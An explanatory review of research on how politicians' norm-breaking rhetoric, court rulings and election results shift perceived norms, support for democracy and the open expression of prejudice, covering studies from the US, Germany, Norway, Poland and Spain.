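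The average effect on trust in elections was close to zero because Trump's supporters and critics reacted in opposite ways. The tweets attacking the election lowered trust by 0.24 standard deviations among people who approved of his performance as president and raised it by 0.11 among those who disapproved. Approvers were about 32 percent of the sample, so the two effects nearly cancelled out (0.32 × (−0.24) + 0.68 × 0.11 ≈ 0). With equal numbers of approvers and disapprovers, the average would have been about −0.07. The sample came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks whose users lean left, so a representative sample might well have shown a small average decline.

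People who approved of Trump also became more likely to say that elections are rigged in favor of the other party. Their agreement rose by 0.43 points on a six-point scale in the second wave, but by 0.24 on average across the last three waves. In the second wave, they were also less willing to accept election losses peacefully, but not in later waves. Clayton and colleagues had expected the effects to grow as people read more tweets, but the effects on these two questions did not.

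These results look more like persuasion than normalization. The tweets contained claims about fraud, and Trump's supporters moved toward believing them. They could believe these claims and still think that losers should concede.

Clayton and colleagues tested normalization more directly by asking participants how accurate it is to say that presidential candidates accept narrow defeats. The tweets did not change the answers overall or among Trump's approvers. But the question was about candidates in general, so a participant could decide that Trump would refuse to concede and still give the same answer. It also did not measure what people think others approve of, which is the other half of the perceived norm.

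Other results also suggested desensitization. Anger at norm-breaking tweets fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points on a four-point scale between the second and third waves, and anxiety fell by about as much. In the fourth wave, participants read new tweets that attacked the election. Those who had read norm-breaking tweets in the earlier waves reported 0.14 to 0.16 points less anger than the comparison group. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether earlier violations reduce people's anger at a new one.

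The evidence is weak, however. Because running many tests produces some apparent effects by chance, Clayton and colleagues applied a stricter standard. Only two of the declines met it, both among people who disapproved of Trump and had read tweets that broke norms unrelated to elections. Their anger at such tweets fell by 0.14 points between waves, and their anxiety about the new election tweets was 0.20 points lower. If these declines are real, they suggest that repetition affects the two camps differently, since Trump's supporters came to believe more of what he said while his critics became less upset by it.

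### Years of earlier exposure

Because participants in every group had been hearing from Trump for years, the experiment could measure only what 20 more norm-breaking tweets added.

According to Pillai and colleagues' curve, reading about a misdeed 20 more times would lower its unethicality rating by about 2.4 points for someone who had read about it once, but by less than 0.02 points for someone who had already read about it 1,000 times. The curve describes repeated headlines, so these numbers don't apply directly to new tweets. But if exposure to a politician works similarly, Clayton and colleagues would have found no normalization even if Trump had already changed people's views substantially.

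In a 2019 experiment, participants read tweets in which Trump attacked the media, Congress and the courts. According to Raw Story's *Donald Trump's tweets attacking the media, Congress, and the courts often backfired*, the tweets mostly had no effect on democratic attitudes or strengthened them. In PsyPost's 2022 version of the same article, Miguel Carreras, a co-author of the study, says that Trump's rhetoric had probably eroded norms among Republicans between 2016 and 2019, so the effect was already "priced in" when the experiment took place. Democrats, by contrast, became more attached to democratic norms after reading the tweets.

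Carreras may be right about Republicans, but the experiment provides no evidence for it, because the result would have been the same if the tweets had never affected them. Exposure could also still have some effect after 2019, since Clayton and colleagues found a fall in election trust among Trump's approvers in 2020.

Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing a politician, as Yeung did, but participants then have no loyalty to him or history with him. They can also run longer experiments. *Third Time's the Charm?*, a 2026 conference paper on hostility between parties and support for democratic norms, uses treatments that last several weeks, because one-time experiments rest on the assumption that attitudes change immediately. Several weeks is still short compared with a presidency, and a longer treatment cannot undo what participants heard before it began.

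### Support for political equality

In the summer of 2022, when Trump was out of office, the political scientists Matthew Hall and James Druckman ran a follow-up experiment. Dolan (2023), in *Trump's norm-violating tweets erode support for political inclusiveness and equality*, reports that the 804 participants were half Republicans who approved of Trump and half Democrats who disapproved. Each read 20 of his tweets, which broke election norms, other norms or none.

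As in 2020, the tweets did not measurably change how much people preferred democracy to autocracy. But when Hall and Druckman asked about specific principles, they found that Trump supporters who read norm-breaking tweets of either kind became less supportive of broad participation in elections, including the idea that everyone should be allowed to vote. Tweets that broke norms unrelated to elections, such as one calling the media the enemy of the people, also lowered their support for political equality. The questions about equality included whether the government should treat members of all religions alike.

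Trump's supporters thus remained as favorable to democracy in general as before, but became less committed to some of its parts. A survey with questions only about democracy in general would have missed this change. Persuasion could again explain some of the change, since a person who comes to believe that mail ballots are fraudulent has a reason to want tighter limits on voting.

The evidence about Trump's opponents is less clear. A news release from Hall's university, *Political rhetoric changes views on democratic principles, study finds* (DeStazio, 2023), reports that they became more supportive of the rule of law after reading the norm-breaking tweets. Dolan calls the change nearly significant and adds that ordinary campaign tweets had a similar effect. Trump's opponents may therefore have been reacting to Trump himself rather than to his violations.

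Hall told DeStazio that leaders who repeat such statements for years will change how large parts of the population think about democracy. His experiment could not test this, because participants answered questions after reading only one set of tweets. Hall and Druckman also recruited only Republicans who approved of Trump and Democrats who did not, so the results do not show how independents or Republican critics of Trump would respond.

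### Which violations people condemn most

People can become less angry about a violation only if it angered them at first, and some violations anger people much more than others. The August 2026 preprint *Do citizens care more about deliberative values than electoral democracy?* describes an experiment with 5,303 people in the United States, England, Germany and Italy. The experiment compares rhetoric that threatens free and fair elections with violations of deliberative norms (standards for political debate, such as giving reasons and respecting opponents).

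The participants disapproved more of the deliberative violations than of attacks on elections, which scholars generally consider more dangerous. This was true in all four countries, whether the offender was a candidate, a legislator or a journalist. People with more populist attitudes were more tolerant of attacks on elections and less tolerant of deliberative violations.

The public may therefore react mildly to an attack on an election because people never minded such attacks much, rather than because they have grown used to them. But comparisons of reactions to different norm violations depend on the examples researchers choose. A vicious insult would probably draw more disapproval than a vague remark about ballot counting, even from people who think fair elections matter more than good manners.

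## How signals from politicians and institutions change perceived norms

In the tweet experiment by Clayton and colleagues, Trump's attacks on elections did not change participants' beliefs about whether presidential candidates accept narrow defeats. Other researchers have changed perceived norms, sometimes with a single message about a court ruling or an opinion poll. In some of their studies, people's own attitudes stayed the same, so a survey of attitudes alone would not have detected the change.

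### Why perceived norms are easier to change

People can't observe what millions of strangers approve of, so they infer it from the evidence they encounter. Tankard and Paluck describe three kinds of evidence, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*: what other people say and do, summaries such as poll results, and the decisions of institutions. Tankard adds that personal opinions are harder to change than perceived norms because opinions depend on a person's other views, such as religious ones.

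A voter might think that losing candidates should concede and that 75 out of 100 voters agree with her. If her party's leader then congratulates a candidate who refused to concede, she might lower her estimate to 60, because a party leader needs votes and presumably knows what voters will tolerate. The leader's message gives her no new reason to think that refusing is right, so she still disapproves, but she now expects less support if she says so.

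### The Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled in favor of same-sex marriage nationwide. Tankard and Paluck studied the public's reaction in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017). Before the ruling, they ran an experiment in which 1,673 people read a made-up forecast, attributed to legal experts, that a favorable ruling was either very likely or very unlikely. Those who read that it was very likely gave higher estimates of public support for gay marriage and had more favorable attitudes themselves.

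Tankard and Paluck also surveyed a different group of 1,063 people five times in the months before and after the decision. Just after the ruling, participants thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage than they had thought before, and they expected support to keep growing. According to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017), the increase was still there weeks later and did not depend on political ideology. Participants' own attitudes toward gay marriage and gay people did not change. A separate data set comparing different people before and after the ruling gave the same result.

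The survey had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the ruling from the effects of the news coverage and celebrations that followed. The experiment partly addresses this problem, because people's expectations about the Court were enough to change perceived norms before it ruled.

It is less clear why attitudes moved in the experiment but not in the survey. The experiment compared people who expected opposite rulings, so some of the difference may have come from participants who became less favorable to gay marriage after reading that the Court would rule against it. A forecast may also briefly affect the answers of people who have just read it without changing their minds.

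Attitudes may still change over a longer period. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* describes a study that found anti-gay bias fell about twice as fast after states legalized same-sex marriage as before. But in the 15 states that had not legalized it themselves, bias rose immediately after the Supreme Court's ruling. Legalization by people's own state seems to have had a different effect from legalization imposed by the Court.

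### A ruling that moved perceived norms the other way

In 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, against majority opinion. Clark, Paluck and colleagues found in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* that perceived support for legal abortion then rose, although it should have fallen if people simply took the Court's rulings as a guide to what the public thinks. They surveyed Americans before a draft of the ruling leaked in May, after the leak, and after the official ruling in June. Between the last two surveys, perceived support rose by 2.4 percentage points in their panel and by 2.0 points in separate cross-sectional samples.

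These changes are small, but Clark and colleagues point out that Americans' actual support for legal abortion had risen by only 6 points over the previous decade. The figures also leave out any effect of the leak itself, because the first survey did not include the question. Personal support for legal abortion did not measurably change in the panel, though it rose by 2.6 points in the cross-sectional samples.

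Clark and colleagues think that people responded more to the public reaction than to the ruling. The media covered the opposition heavily, and Twitter users widely shared polls in which most Americans favored legal abortion. In 2015 the public reaction favored the ruling, so the same explanation could account for some of Tankard and Paluck's result. In 2022 the reaction opposed the ruling, and perceived norms moved with the reaction. A party leader who excuses a norm violation might therefore strengthen the perceived norm if enough people object in public. Similarly, Brady and Effron found that repetition no longer softened people's judgment of a misdeed when they knew that many others were outraged by it.

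The Court did influence some people directly. After the leak, Republicans' support for overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that established the right to abortion, rose by 5.7 points in the panel and 12.2 points in the cross-sectional samples. Over the panel's three waves, Republicans' ratings of the Court's legitimacy rose by 7.8 points, while Democrats' fell by 11.3 points. Other controversial rulings in June may have contributed to these changes. Still, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to the same institution, and they can also react differently to the same politician.

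### Anti-immigrant statements by mainstream and radical-right politicians

In *How Mainstream Politicians Erode Norms*, Valentim, Dinas and Ziblatt (2025) compared how two kinds of politician in Germany affect the norm of tolerance toward immigrants. This norm is not a rule about elections, but people learn what others accept in much the same way in both cases.

*The Effect of Elite Cues on the Anti-Prejudice Norm* (Valentim, Chua and colleagues, 2022) is a registered plan for a survey of 2,000 Germans that includes two experiments. Participants would see xenophobic statements by mainstream politicians, similar statements by radical-right politicians, or statements on an unrelated topic. The survey would then measure how willing they were to violate the norm against prejudice and to punish others who violated it, and what they thought other people did and believed.

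Valentim and colleagues found that statements by mainstream politicians eroded the norm more than similar statements by radical-right politicians. Statements by mainstream-right politicians weakened the norm in the eyes of right-wing participants. Statements by radical-right politicians caused a backlash among left-wing participants, who were more attached to the norm to begin with. Left-wing participants did not react this way to the mainstream right.

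Both reactions contribute to the difference between the two kinds of speaker. Suppose that participants are split equally among left, center and right. If a mainstream politician's statement lowers the right's estimate of the norm's strength by 6 points and affects nobody else, the average falls by 2. If a radical-right politician's statement raises the left's estimate by 6 points and affects nobody else, the average rises by 2. The two averages then differ by 4 points, but the mainstream politician has eroded the perceived norm by only 2. Only a comparison with the control group can separate erosion from backlash.

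The results for the left and right are also less certain than the main comparison. If 2,000 people were divided equally among three conditions, the margin of error for a difference between two conditions would be about 0.11 standard deviations. It would be about 0.19 within a group containing a third of the participants, and about 0.26 for the difference between the effects on two such groups, left and right, so chance could easily produce an apparent contrast. Random assignment also doesn't make left-wing and right-wing participants alike in other respects, so a difference in their reactions could be due to education or age instead of ideology.

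### Status, surprise or party loyalty

Valentim and colleagues argue that mainstream politicians have more influence because they represent more of the population or have higher status. Both explanations are plausible, but others are possible.

One possible explanation is surprise. Voters expect anti-immigrant statements from the radical-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), so they learn little from them about what society accepts. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the norm against such statements has weakened. She believes a mainstream politician would make one with probability 0.4 if the norm had weakened and 0.1 if it had not. By Bayes' rule, hearing the statement raises her estimate to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.07), or about 63 percent. If she thinks the probabilities for an AfD politician are 0.95 and 0.9, her estimate rises only to 31 percent. This would explain why AfD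 statements have little effect, even if mainstream politicians had no special status, but it would not by itself explain why the left reacted against AfD statements.

Party loyalty could also explain the pattern. Right-wing voters may follow mainstream-right politicians because they trust their own side, and left-wing voters may react against the AfD because they detest it. An experiment could test this with an anti-immigrant statement by a center-left Social Democrat. The statement should weaken the perceived norm among voters on both the left and right if status or surprise matters most, but mainly among those on the left if party loyalty does.

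The AfD now often leads opinion polls, according to the German broadcaster DW, and its growth makes another test possible. If a politician's influence depends on how many people they represent, AfD statements should now erode the norm more than they used to. If it depends on status, the effect of those statements may depend on how other parties treat the AfD. Daur (2024), in *Legitimize or Delegitimize?*, argues that voters come to see a former pariah party as more legitimate when mainstream parties start to describe it as democratic.

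Karcic's *How Mainstream Accommodation of Far-Right Rhetoric Weakens Anti-Prejudice Norms* also supports the basic finding about mainstream rhetoric, but the effect varied by country. In two preregistered survey experiments with 7,200 people in Germany and Denmark, prejudiced statements by mainstream parties weakened the perceived norm against prejudice considerably in Germany but less in Denmark. Danish mainstream parties adopted a hard line on immigration years ago, so another such statement may no longer surprise anyone. This would favor the surprise explanation, but the comparison can't settle it because the two countries also differ in many other ways.

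Karcic also documents a rise in hostile rhetoric by mainstream parties and finds that it is associated with weaker norms against supporting the far right and more openly expressed prejudice. However, politicians may adopt such rhetoric because voters already accept it. They may also have an electoral reason to do so. Guenther and Nunnari (2025) found that support for the AfD fell when Germans saw the center-right Christian Democrats as closer to the public's views on immigration. Election results can send signals too. Valentim argues in Verfassungsblog that people feel freer to express far-right views once a far-right party has entered parliament.

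### Support for strongman rule in Norway

*Is Support for Authoritarian Rule Contagious?* (Dahlum, Hanson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in Norway that tested whether learning other people's views changes a person's own. These experiments are more directly about democratic norms because they concern strong leaders who bypass parliament and elections.

The first experiment took place in a military camp. Over 1,300 recruits said how far they agreed that it is important to have a strongman leader if he gets things done. The army then assigned them to rooms at random, so they could not choose roommates who already agreed with them. After eight weeks of basic training, they answered the question again. Recruits had become more favorable to strongman rule if their roommates were initially more favorable to it, and less favorable if their roommates were initially less so.

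Dahlum and colleagues acknowledge that the roommates could have influenced each other in several ways. A recruit might have heard persuasive arguments, or imitated an admired roommate who happened to like strong leaders. A second experiment therefore gave recruits only information about their peers' answers. One group read that strongman rule was fairly popular because only a minority strongly disagreed with the statement supporting it. The other read that it was fairly unpopular because more recruits disagreed than agreed.

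Both descriptions were true. For example, if 20 percent of recruits strongly disagreed, 25 percent disagreed, 25 percent were neutral and 30 percent agreed, strong opponents would be a minority, but all opponents together would outnumber supporters by 45 percent to 30. A journalist could use the same poll to make strongman rule look popular or unpopular without misreporting any numbers.

Reading about how popular strongman rule was changed what recruits believed about their peers and what they said they wanted themselves. Dolan (2026) reports in *Anti-democratic attitudes are highly contagious, new psychology study finds* that even some recruits who had strongly rejected strongman rule became more accepting of it when they read that it was popular. Recruits who read that it was unpopular became less accepting. Dahlum and colleagues found similar effects among 1,500 Norwegian citizens and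 in a sample of over 25,000 people from more than 29 countries.

These results differ from Tankard and Paluck's survey, in which perceived norms changed but attitudes did not. Many people may never have thought much about whether a leder should bypass parliament, whereas by 2015 most Americans had probably formed a view on gay marriage. The timing also differed, because the Norwegian participants answered right after reading about other people's views. Tankard and Paluck's experiment, in which attitudes did change, is a closer parallel. The results from the eight weeks in the camp are better evidence of a real change in attitudes, but the recruits could also persuade one another.

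Andreas Kotsadam, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the team does not know how long the changes last. He also said that basic training did not make recruits more authoritarian on average. The recruits were young and lived together day and night, so their roommates probably influenced them more than neighbors or colleagues influence most adults.

Dahlum and colleagues suggest that social influence could amplify a shock to public opinion, because people who change their minds then influence others. As a simple illustration, suppose that whenever average support for strongman rule rises by one point, each person's own support rises by a further *b* points. A shock that would raise support by *s* points without social influence then raises it by *s*/(1 − *b*) points in total. With *b* at 0.2, a 5-point shock grows to 6.25 points, and with *b* at 0.8 it grows to 25. Moderate social influence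 therefore adds little, unless people wait to show support until a threshold number of others have, in which case a small shock could set off a much larger change.

Politicians can learn from the same kind of information. Valentim studied Swiss referendums, which reveal how people vote in private. When the results showed that far-right parties' positions were more popular than expected, those parties became more exclusionary.

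### Claims that a violation protects democracy

Leaders who weaken democracy often say that they are saving it. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in 2024, he said he was protecting the constitutional order. If such claims worked, a leader could make a violation look like a way of upholding the norm. *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy* (Bor and Mazepus, 2026) tested two such claims, one that appeals to the government's majority and one that says the opposing party threatens democracy.

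In the days before the 2024 US election, 3,008 Americans read a mock news article about a new state election law. The law let the Secretary of State appoint special election commissioners in any county with suspected fraud, and order new elections after finding any evidence of wrongdoing. Bor and Mazepus randomly varied which party had passed the law and whether its spokesperson appealed to the majority, blamed the other party or declined to comment. On a scale from 0 to 1, people supported the law 0.10 more when their own party had passed it. Appealing to the majority raised support by 0.004 and blaming the other party raised it by 0.01, differences that could easily have arisen by chance.

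Only 56 percent of participants could say which party had passed the law in the article, and 59 percent could identify the justification. Among attentive readers, the justifications raised support by 0.05 and 0.06, still far less than the 0.27 difference between laws passed by a person's own party and those passed by the other party. These figures are less reliable because attentive readers may differ from the other participants.

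In the second experiment, 2,000 adults in Poland read about a plan to bring public media under government control. To make sure they paid attention, those who misremembered the article had to read it again. Support was 0.20 higher when the government came from participants' favorite party than when it came from their least favorite. The appeal to the majority again had no clear effect, while the claim about the opposing party raised support by 0.04. Among people who read about their favorite party, the two justifications raised support by 0.06 and 0.08.

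The American experiment may understate the effect of justifications. The question measuring support described the law as "passed to prevent fraud in elections", so even people in the control group had read a reason to approve of it. Earlier studies also found larger effects. Clayton found that justifications made groundwork actions seem less threatening, and Bor and Mazepus cite experiments in Britain and Spain in which appeals to the majority increased support for reforms that weaken democracy.

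Many earlier experiments described a policy briefly, whereas in Bor and Mazepus' articles an opposition politician and a nonpartisan organization always criticized it. This is more like news coverage in a country with a free press, so the experiments do not show how well the same claims would work once a government had silenced its critics. The experiments also measured support for the policy, not what people thought others would accept. A justification that persuades few people could still make a leader's existing supporters more comfortable defending a violation in public.

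## Election victories and the open expression of prejudice

Elections can also change perceived norms, because a secret ballot lets people support what they would not defend in public, and the results show how many did. Most research on this effect concerns prejudice against immigrants and minorities. The norm against expressing prejudice is only a proxy for democratic norms, since it doesn't govern how parties compete. But researchers have measured private and public behavior separately, so this research provides some of the clearest evidence on preference falsification.

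### How people come to hide a common opinion

Preference falsification can sustain itself. People who hide a view for fear of disapproval make it look rarer than it is, which gives others who share it more reason to hide it. The result is pluralistic ignorance. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) mention in *From Extreme to Mainstream* that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. They also cite the economist Timur Kuran's account of the Soviet Union in the late 1980s, where many people opposed the communist regime but thought others supported it, a mistake that a referendum would quickly have corrected.

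Bursztyn and colleagues use a model to show how news about other people's views can change public behavior. In a simplified version, a woman who opposes immigration decides whether to donate to an anti-immigration group while others watch. Donating is worth *V* to her in itself, and it would be worth *h* to her if all the observers believed that she agreed with them. She thinks that a share *p* of the observers oppose immigration. If observers take her action at face value, donating gives her *V* + *hp* and refusing gives her *h*(1 − *p*), so she donates when *V* is greater than *h*(1 − 2*p*).

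With *V* at 1 and *h* at 5, she donates if she thinks more than 40 percent of observers agree with her. A supporter of immigration who gains 1 from refusing donates only if he thinks more than 60 percent of observers oppose immigration. An election that raised everyone's estimate of the share opposed from 35 to 45 percent would therefore lead opponents like her to donate publicly, without changing anyone's opinion of immigration. Private donations would stay the same because nobody observes them.

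### Donations in Pittsburgh

Between August and October 2018, Bursztyn and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh metropolitan area. Donald Trump won that area in 2016, but Hillary Clinton won the county that contains the city. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell half the participants that Trump had won "Pittsburgh's metropolitan area" and the other half that Clinton had won "Pittsburgh's county".

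They then asked each participant to authorize a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants to reduce both legal and illegal immigration. To make its position clear, they quoted its founder's view that European-American society can survive only with a European-American majority. The donation cost participants nothing, and anyone who refused to authorize it gave up a one-dollar bonus.

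Half the participants read that a website would report the results only as percentages. The other half read that their individual decisions would appear on the website, which other local participants could visit, and that the survey company already had their names. No names actually appeared.

The table shows the results of this experiment and of a second one, in which Democrats decided how much money to give to some of the donors.

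| | Clinton won, private donation | Clinton won, public donation | Trump won, private donation | Trump won, public donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh participants who authorized the donation | 30% | 20% | 31% | 33% |
| Average amount Democrats gave a donor, out of $2 | $0.78 | $0.81 | $0.78 | $0.88 |
| Democrats who gave the donor nothing | 18% | 21% | 22% | 8% |

Among participants who read that Clinton had won, the donation rate was a third lower in public than in private. Among those who read that Trump had won, the two rates were about the same. News of Trump's local victory raised the public donation rate by 13 percentage points and left the private rate almost unchanged.

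The private donations rule out several other explanations. If participants had taken Trump's victory as a reason to oppose immigration, or had become more eager to earn the dollar, they would have donated more in private too. Participants who read about Trump's victory did give higher estimates of how many Pittsburgh voters agreed with the founder's statement, at 50.1 percent compared with 42.6 percent among those who read about Clinton's. But Bursztyn and colleagues asked for these estimates after the donation, so some donors may have raised theirs to make their own choice look more normal.

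The experiment can't show whether the news about Trump removed a stigma or the news about Clinton created one. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, run on Mechanical Turk around the 2016 election, supports the first explanation. Shortly before the election, participants who had received no information about Trump's popularity were less likely to donate if they expected a surveyor to know about it. In the week after his victory, that gap disappeared.

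Bursztyn and colleagues detected no change in private views, but they measured those views only minutes after participants read a single fact. They think the views could change later, as people hear xenophobic opinions more often.

### How Democrats treated the donors

An election result can also affect the people who would normally punish a violation. In November 2018, Bursztyn and colleagues gave 1,830 Democrats $2 each to divide with someone who had authorized the donation in the Pittsburgh experiment. The Democrats learned whether the donor had acted in private or in public and whether Trump or Clinton had won the donor's area, but not that the area was Pittsburgh or that the donor had earned a dollar.

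Democrats were most generous to people who had donated in public in an area Trump had won. They gave these donors an average of 7 cents more than public donors from a Clinton area, a difference on the border of statistical significance. But the share of Democrats who gave nothing was 8 percent for donors from the Trump area and 21 percent for those from the Clinton area, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

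Bursztyn and colleagues' explanation for this leniency is that where Trump is popular, someone may donate in public just to fit in, so a public donation is weaker evidence of xenophobia. Private donors do not have this motive, and the Democrats did not give more to those from Trump areas. They would have done so if they had simply been more forgiving of views they thought were common.

Participants who read that Trump had won were about as likely to donate in private as in public, so there is little sign that tolerant people in Pittsburgh donated to please their neighbors. The Democrats seem to have made allowances for pressure that hardly existed, and most donors probably did not deserve the excuse. Voters might also excuse a legislator who defends a candidate's refusal to concede, if they assume the legislator is only afraid of the candidate's supporters.

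### What people thought was acceptable after 2016 and 2024

Pacific Standard's *Trump's Election Made Bigotry More Acceptable* describes a study of the 2016 election by the psychologists Crandall, Miller and White (2018). Before and after the vote, they asked some people how they felt about various social groups, and asked other people how acceptable it was to express negative feelings about the same groups. After the election, both Clinton and Trump supporters thought prejudice against groups Trump had targeted was more acceptable. Their answers about other groups hardly changed, so a general decline in politeness is an unlikely explanation.

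Yet people rated themselves as less prejudiced toward the targeted groups than they had before the election. Crandall and his colleagues suggest that people judge their own prejudice by comparing themselves with everyone else. A woman whose feelings had not changed might rate herself as less prejudiced after the election because she now thought the rest of the country was more prejudiced. A researcher who looked only at her rating would wrongly conclude that she had become more tolerant.

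The same laboratory repeated the study in 2024 and reported the results in *Changing Norms Following the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026). Before the election, 362 students rated social groups, and 261 others did so afterward. Another 188 people rated how negatively Trump had spoken about each of the 128 groups during his campaign. Arnold and colleagues found that both the perceived acceptability of prejudice and people's own prejudice were mostly stable. But the more negatively Trump had spoken about a group, the more the perceived acceptability of prejudice against it rose, and this time people's own prejudice rose as well.

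One possible reason, according to *Donald Trump’s 2024 election win increased the social acceptability of prejudice* (Dolan, 2026), is that Trump's second victory was less surprising, so people had less reason to change their standard of comparison. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results and would need a separate test. The students were mostly white women at one midwestern university, and the study lasted only a few weeks. The finding about perceived acceptability is better supported because it appeared in both elections and among supporters of both parties.

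Inflammatory speech can have a similar effect before an election is decided. For *The Trump Effect* (2021), Newman and colleagues ran an online experiment during the primaries, in March and April 2016. Highly prejudiced participants who read Trump's inflammatory statements about Latino immigrants became more likely to see prejudiced behavior as acceptable. The effect was stronger when participants also learned that other politicians tacitly condoned his statements. In Neuroscience News' *Research finds support for ‘Trump effect’*, the researchers say that condemnation by other politicians does little to suppress prejudice once it has been activated. This suggests that party leaders who seem to tolerate a violation by staying silent cannot fully undo the effect by condemning it later.

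### Europeans' answers after Trump's victory

*Global Racist Contagion Following Donald Trump's Election* (Giani and Méon, 2019) uses European Social Survey interviews that were under way in 13 countries when Trump won in 2016. Europeans interviewed after the result reported more racial bias in their views on policy than those interviewed before it. Reported bias fell after Barack Obama's first victory in 2008 and did not measurably change after George W. Bush and Obama won re-election. This pattern would be expected if people learn most from surprising results, though re-election also kept the same president in office.

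The increase in racial bias that Giani and Méon found was a wider gap between opposition to immigrants of a different race and opposition to immigrants of the same race. In their 2017 working paper, the first did not change, while the second fell. For example, if opposition to immigrants of a different race stayed at 50 percent and opposition to those of the same race fell from 40 to 36 percent, the gap would widen from 10 points to 14 without anyone becoming more hostile. Other researchers who studied European opinion around the same election found that people became more favorable to international mobility, with no sign that illiberal beliefs had spread.

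It's also unclear what Europeans could have learned about their own societies from an American vote. Pittsburgh participants read about an election their neighbors had voted in, while a European could at most conclude that such views had become more respectable in general. The same change in answers may therefore have a different cause in Europe.

### When a radical-right party enters parliament

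Voters often conceal their support for radical-right parties. In *Parliamentary Representation and the Normalization of Radical Right Support* (2021), Valentim found that post-election surveys capture only about 80 percent of these parties' official vote share. Surveys do not understate the vote for other types of parties in this way.

Valentim used this gap to test whether winning seats makes a party's voters more open about supporting it. Many countries give seats only to parties that pass a legal threshold, such as 5 percent of the vote. A party with 5.1 percent is hardly more popular than one with 4.9, but only the first enters parliament. Valentim compared radical-right parties just above and just below their thresholds. The share of voters who admitted voting for their party was 40 to 50 percentage points higher when the party had entered parliament.

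This design separates two explanations that the Pittsburgh experiment does not. People learn from an election how popular a party is, and the party may also gain a place in a respected institution. Parties just above and just below the threshold have almost the same support, so the difference in openness probably comes from the seats. Valentim also found a larger effect among people interviewed longer after the election. Voters seem to have learned gradually that others would tolerate their choice, since a response to the vote count alone should have been immediate.

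He found a smaller change in Britain, where two more out of every ten voters for the UK Independence Party admitted their vote after it first entered the national parliament. This comparison covers different years, so other events could have contributed. Differences between survey methods provide further evidence. Once a radical-right party was in parliament, people said they liked it more when answering an interviewer than when answering privately, and this effect was much stronger among right-wing voters. As in Pittsburgh, people's willingness to reveal a preference changed, which is little evidence of how many people held it.

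### A panel in which expressed prejudice fell

The political scientist Daniel Hopkins and his student Samantha Washington looked for a rise in prejudice under Trump, using a panel survey of Americans conducted 13 times between 2008 and 2018. On most measures, white Americans expressed less prejudice against Black and Hispanic people after the 2016 campaign and election than before. Bownds (2019) reprints their abstract in *With the rise of Trump, the fall of racial prejudice?*

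Participants in Hopkins and Washington's (2020) study rated the work ethic and trustworthiness of different groups, including their own. The study measured prejudice by how much higher white participants rated white people than others. The Democratic Strategist (2020) explains that this makes prejudice easier to admit, since someone can praise Black people and still rate white people higher. This measure also makes the decline harder to explain as a change in people's standard of comparison, because participants never had to say how prejudiced they were.

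Most of this evidence is compatible with the studies that found normalization, because their results could occur without white Americans becoming more prejudiced on average. Crandall and his colleagues measured how acceptable people thought prejudice was, which can rise while the average person's own prejudice falls. In Pittsburgh, public donations rose because people who would already have donated in private became willing to donate publicly.

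An average can also hide opposite changes, as it did in Clayton and colleagues' tweet experiment. Hopkins suggests in Penn Today that Trump may have galvanized a small number of highly prejudiced people while pushing millions of others to affirm that they were different. The foundation Democracy Fund also reports in *Pushed and Pulled* (2024) that Democrats in particular became more likely to blame racial inequality on structural causes during Trump's first term.

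Findings conflict on whether prejudice increased among Trump's supporters. *Changes in Americans' prejudices during the presidency of Donald Trump* (Ruisch and Ferguson, 2022) reports 13 studies with over 10,000 participants, which found that racial and religious prejudice increased among his supporters and decreased among his opponents. Hopkins and Washington found that prejudice declined in both parties, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the declines were larger among Democrats.

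The studies may differ partly because of who took part and whom they judged. Republicans and Trump supporters are not the same people, and Ruisch and Ferguson included prejudice against Muslims, whom Hopkins and Washington did not study. BPS Research Digest's *Prejudice among Trump supporters increased after he became president* (2022) reports that the increase among supporters appeared for only some of the groups. Supporters also said that people they respected had become more critical of Muslims, which fits an explanation based on perceived norms. These differences may not explain the whole disagreement, and it remains uncertain whether Trump supporters' private attitudes hardened.

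Surveys can also miss changes in behavior. Goldstein and Hamilton, in *Dog Whistles and Work Hours*, used government employment data for the five months after the 2016 election and found that Black hourly workers temporarily lost hours and earnings relative to white workers, depending on local support for Trump. A few employers who felt freer to discriminate could cause such losses even while average attitudes improved.

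### Whether stigma can be restored

If people express a view more freely because they have learned it is common, campaigners might try to silence it again by telling them that others disapprove. In June and July 2024, researchers tested this approach on 5,526 adults in Spain, using messages about Vox, a radical-right party that was then the third largest in the lower house of parliament. One group read a neutral message about Vox. A second read that fellow citizens considered the party unacceptable, a third that the media did, and a fourth that political leaders did. All participants then said how acceptable they found Vox, how acceptable they thought others found it, and how likely they and others were to punish its open supporters.

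None of the three messages increased stigma overall. The message about fellow citizens reduced it, mainly among left-wing participants. The researchers suggest that normalization may be a "one-way street", because voters who have learned that many people agree with them can't easily forget it.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because only the message about the media clearly changed the belief it was meant to change. Participants who read that other citizens rejected Vox did not come to believe it. The messages also contained no figures on public opinion. The experiment therefore showed that short, unsupported claims do not persuade people who have seen the party succeed, but it could not test what would happen if people came to believe that the party's support had collapsed.

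In Bursztyn and colleagues' model, such news would restore the stigma, because opponents of immigration would again expect disapproval. There is some evidence that perceived norms can recover. Clark and colleagues found that Americans perceived more public support for legal abortion after the Supreme Court ruled against it, and in Giani and Méon's study Europeans reported less racial bias after Obama's first victory. Both changes followed major public events, which are harder to dismiss than a paragraph in a survey.

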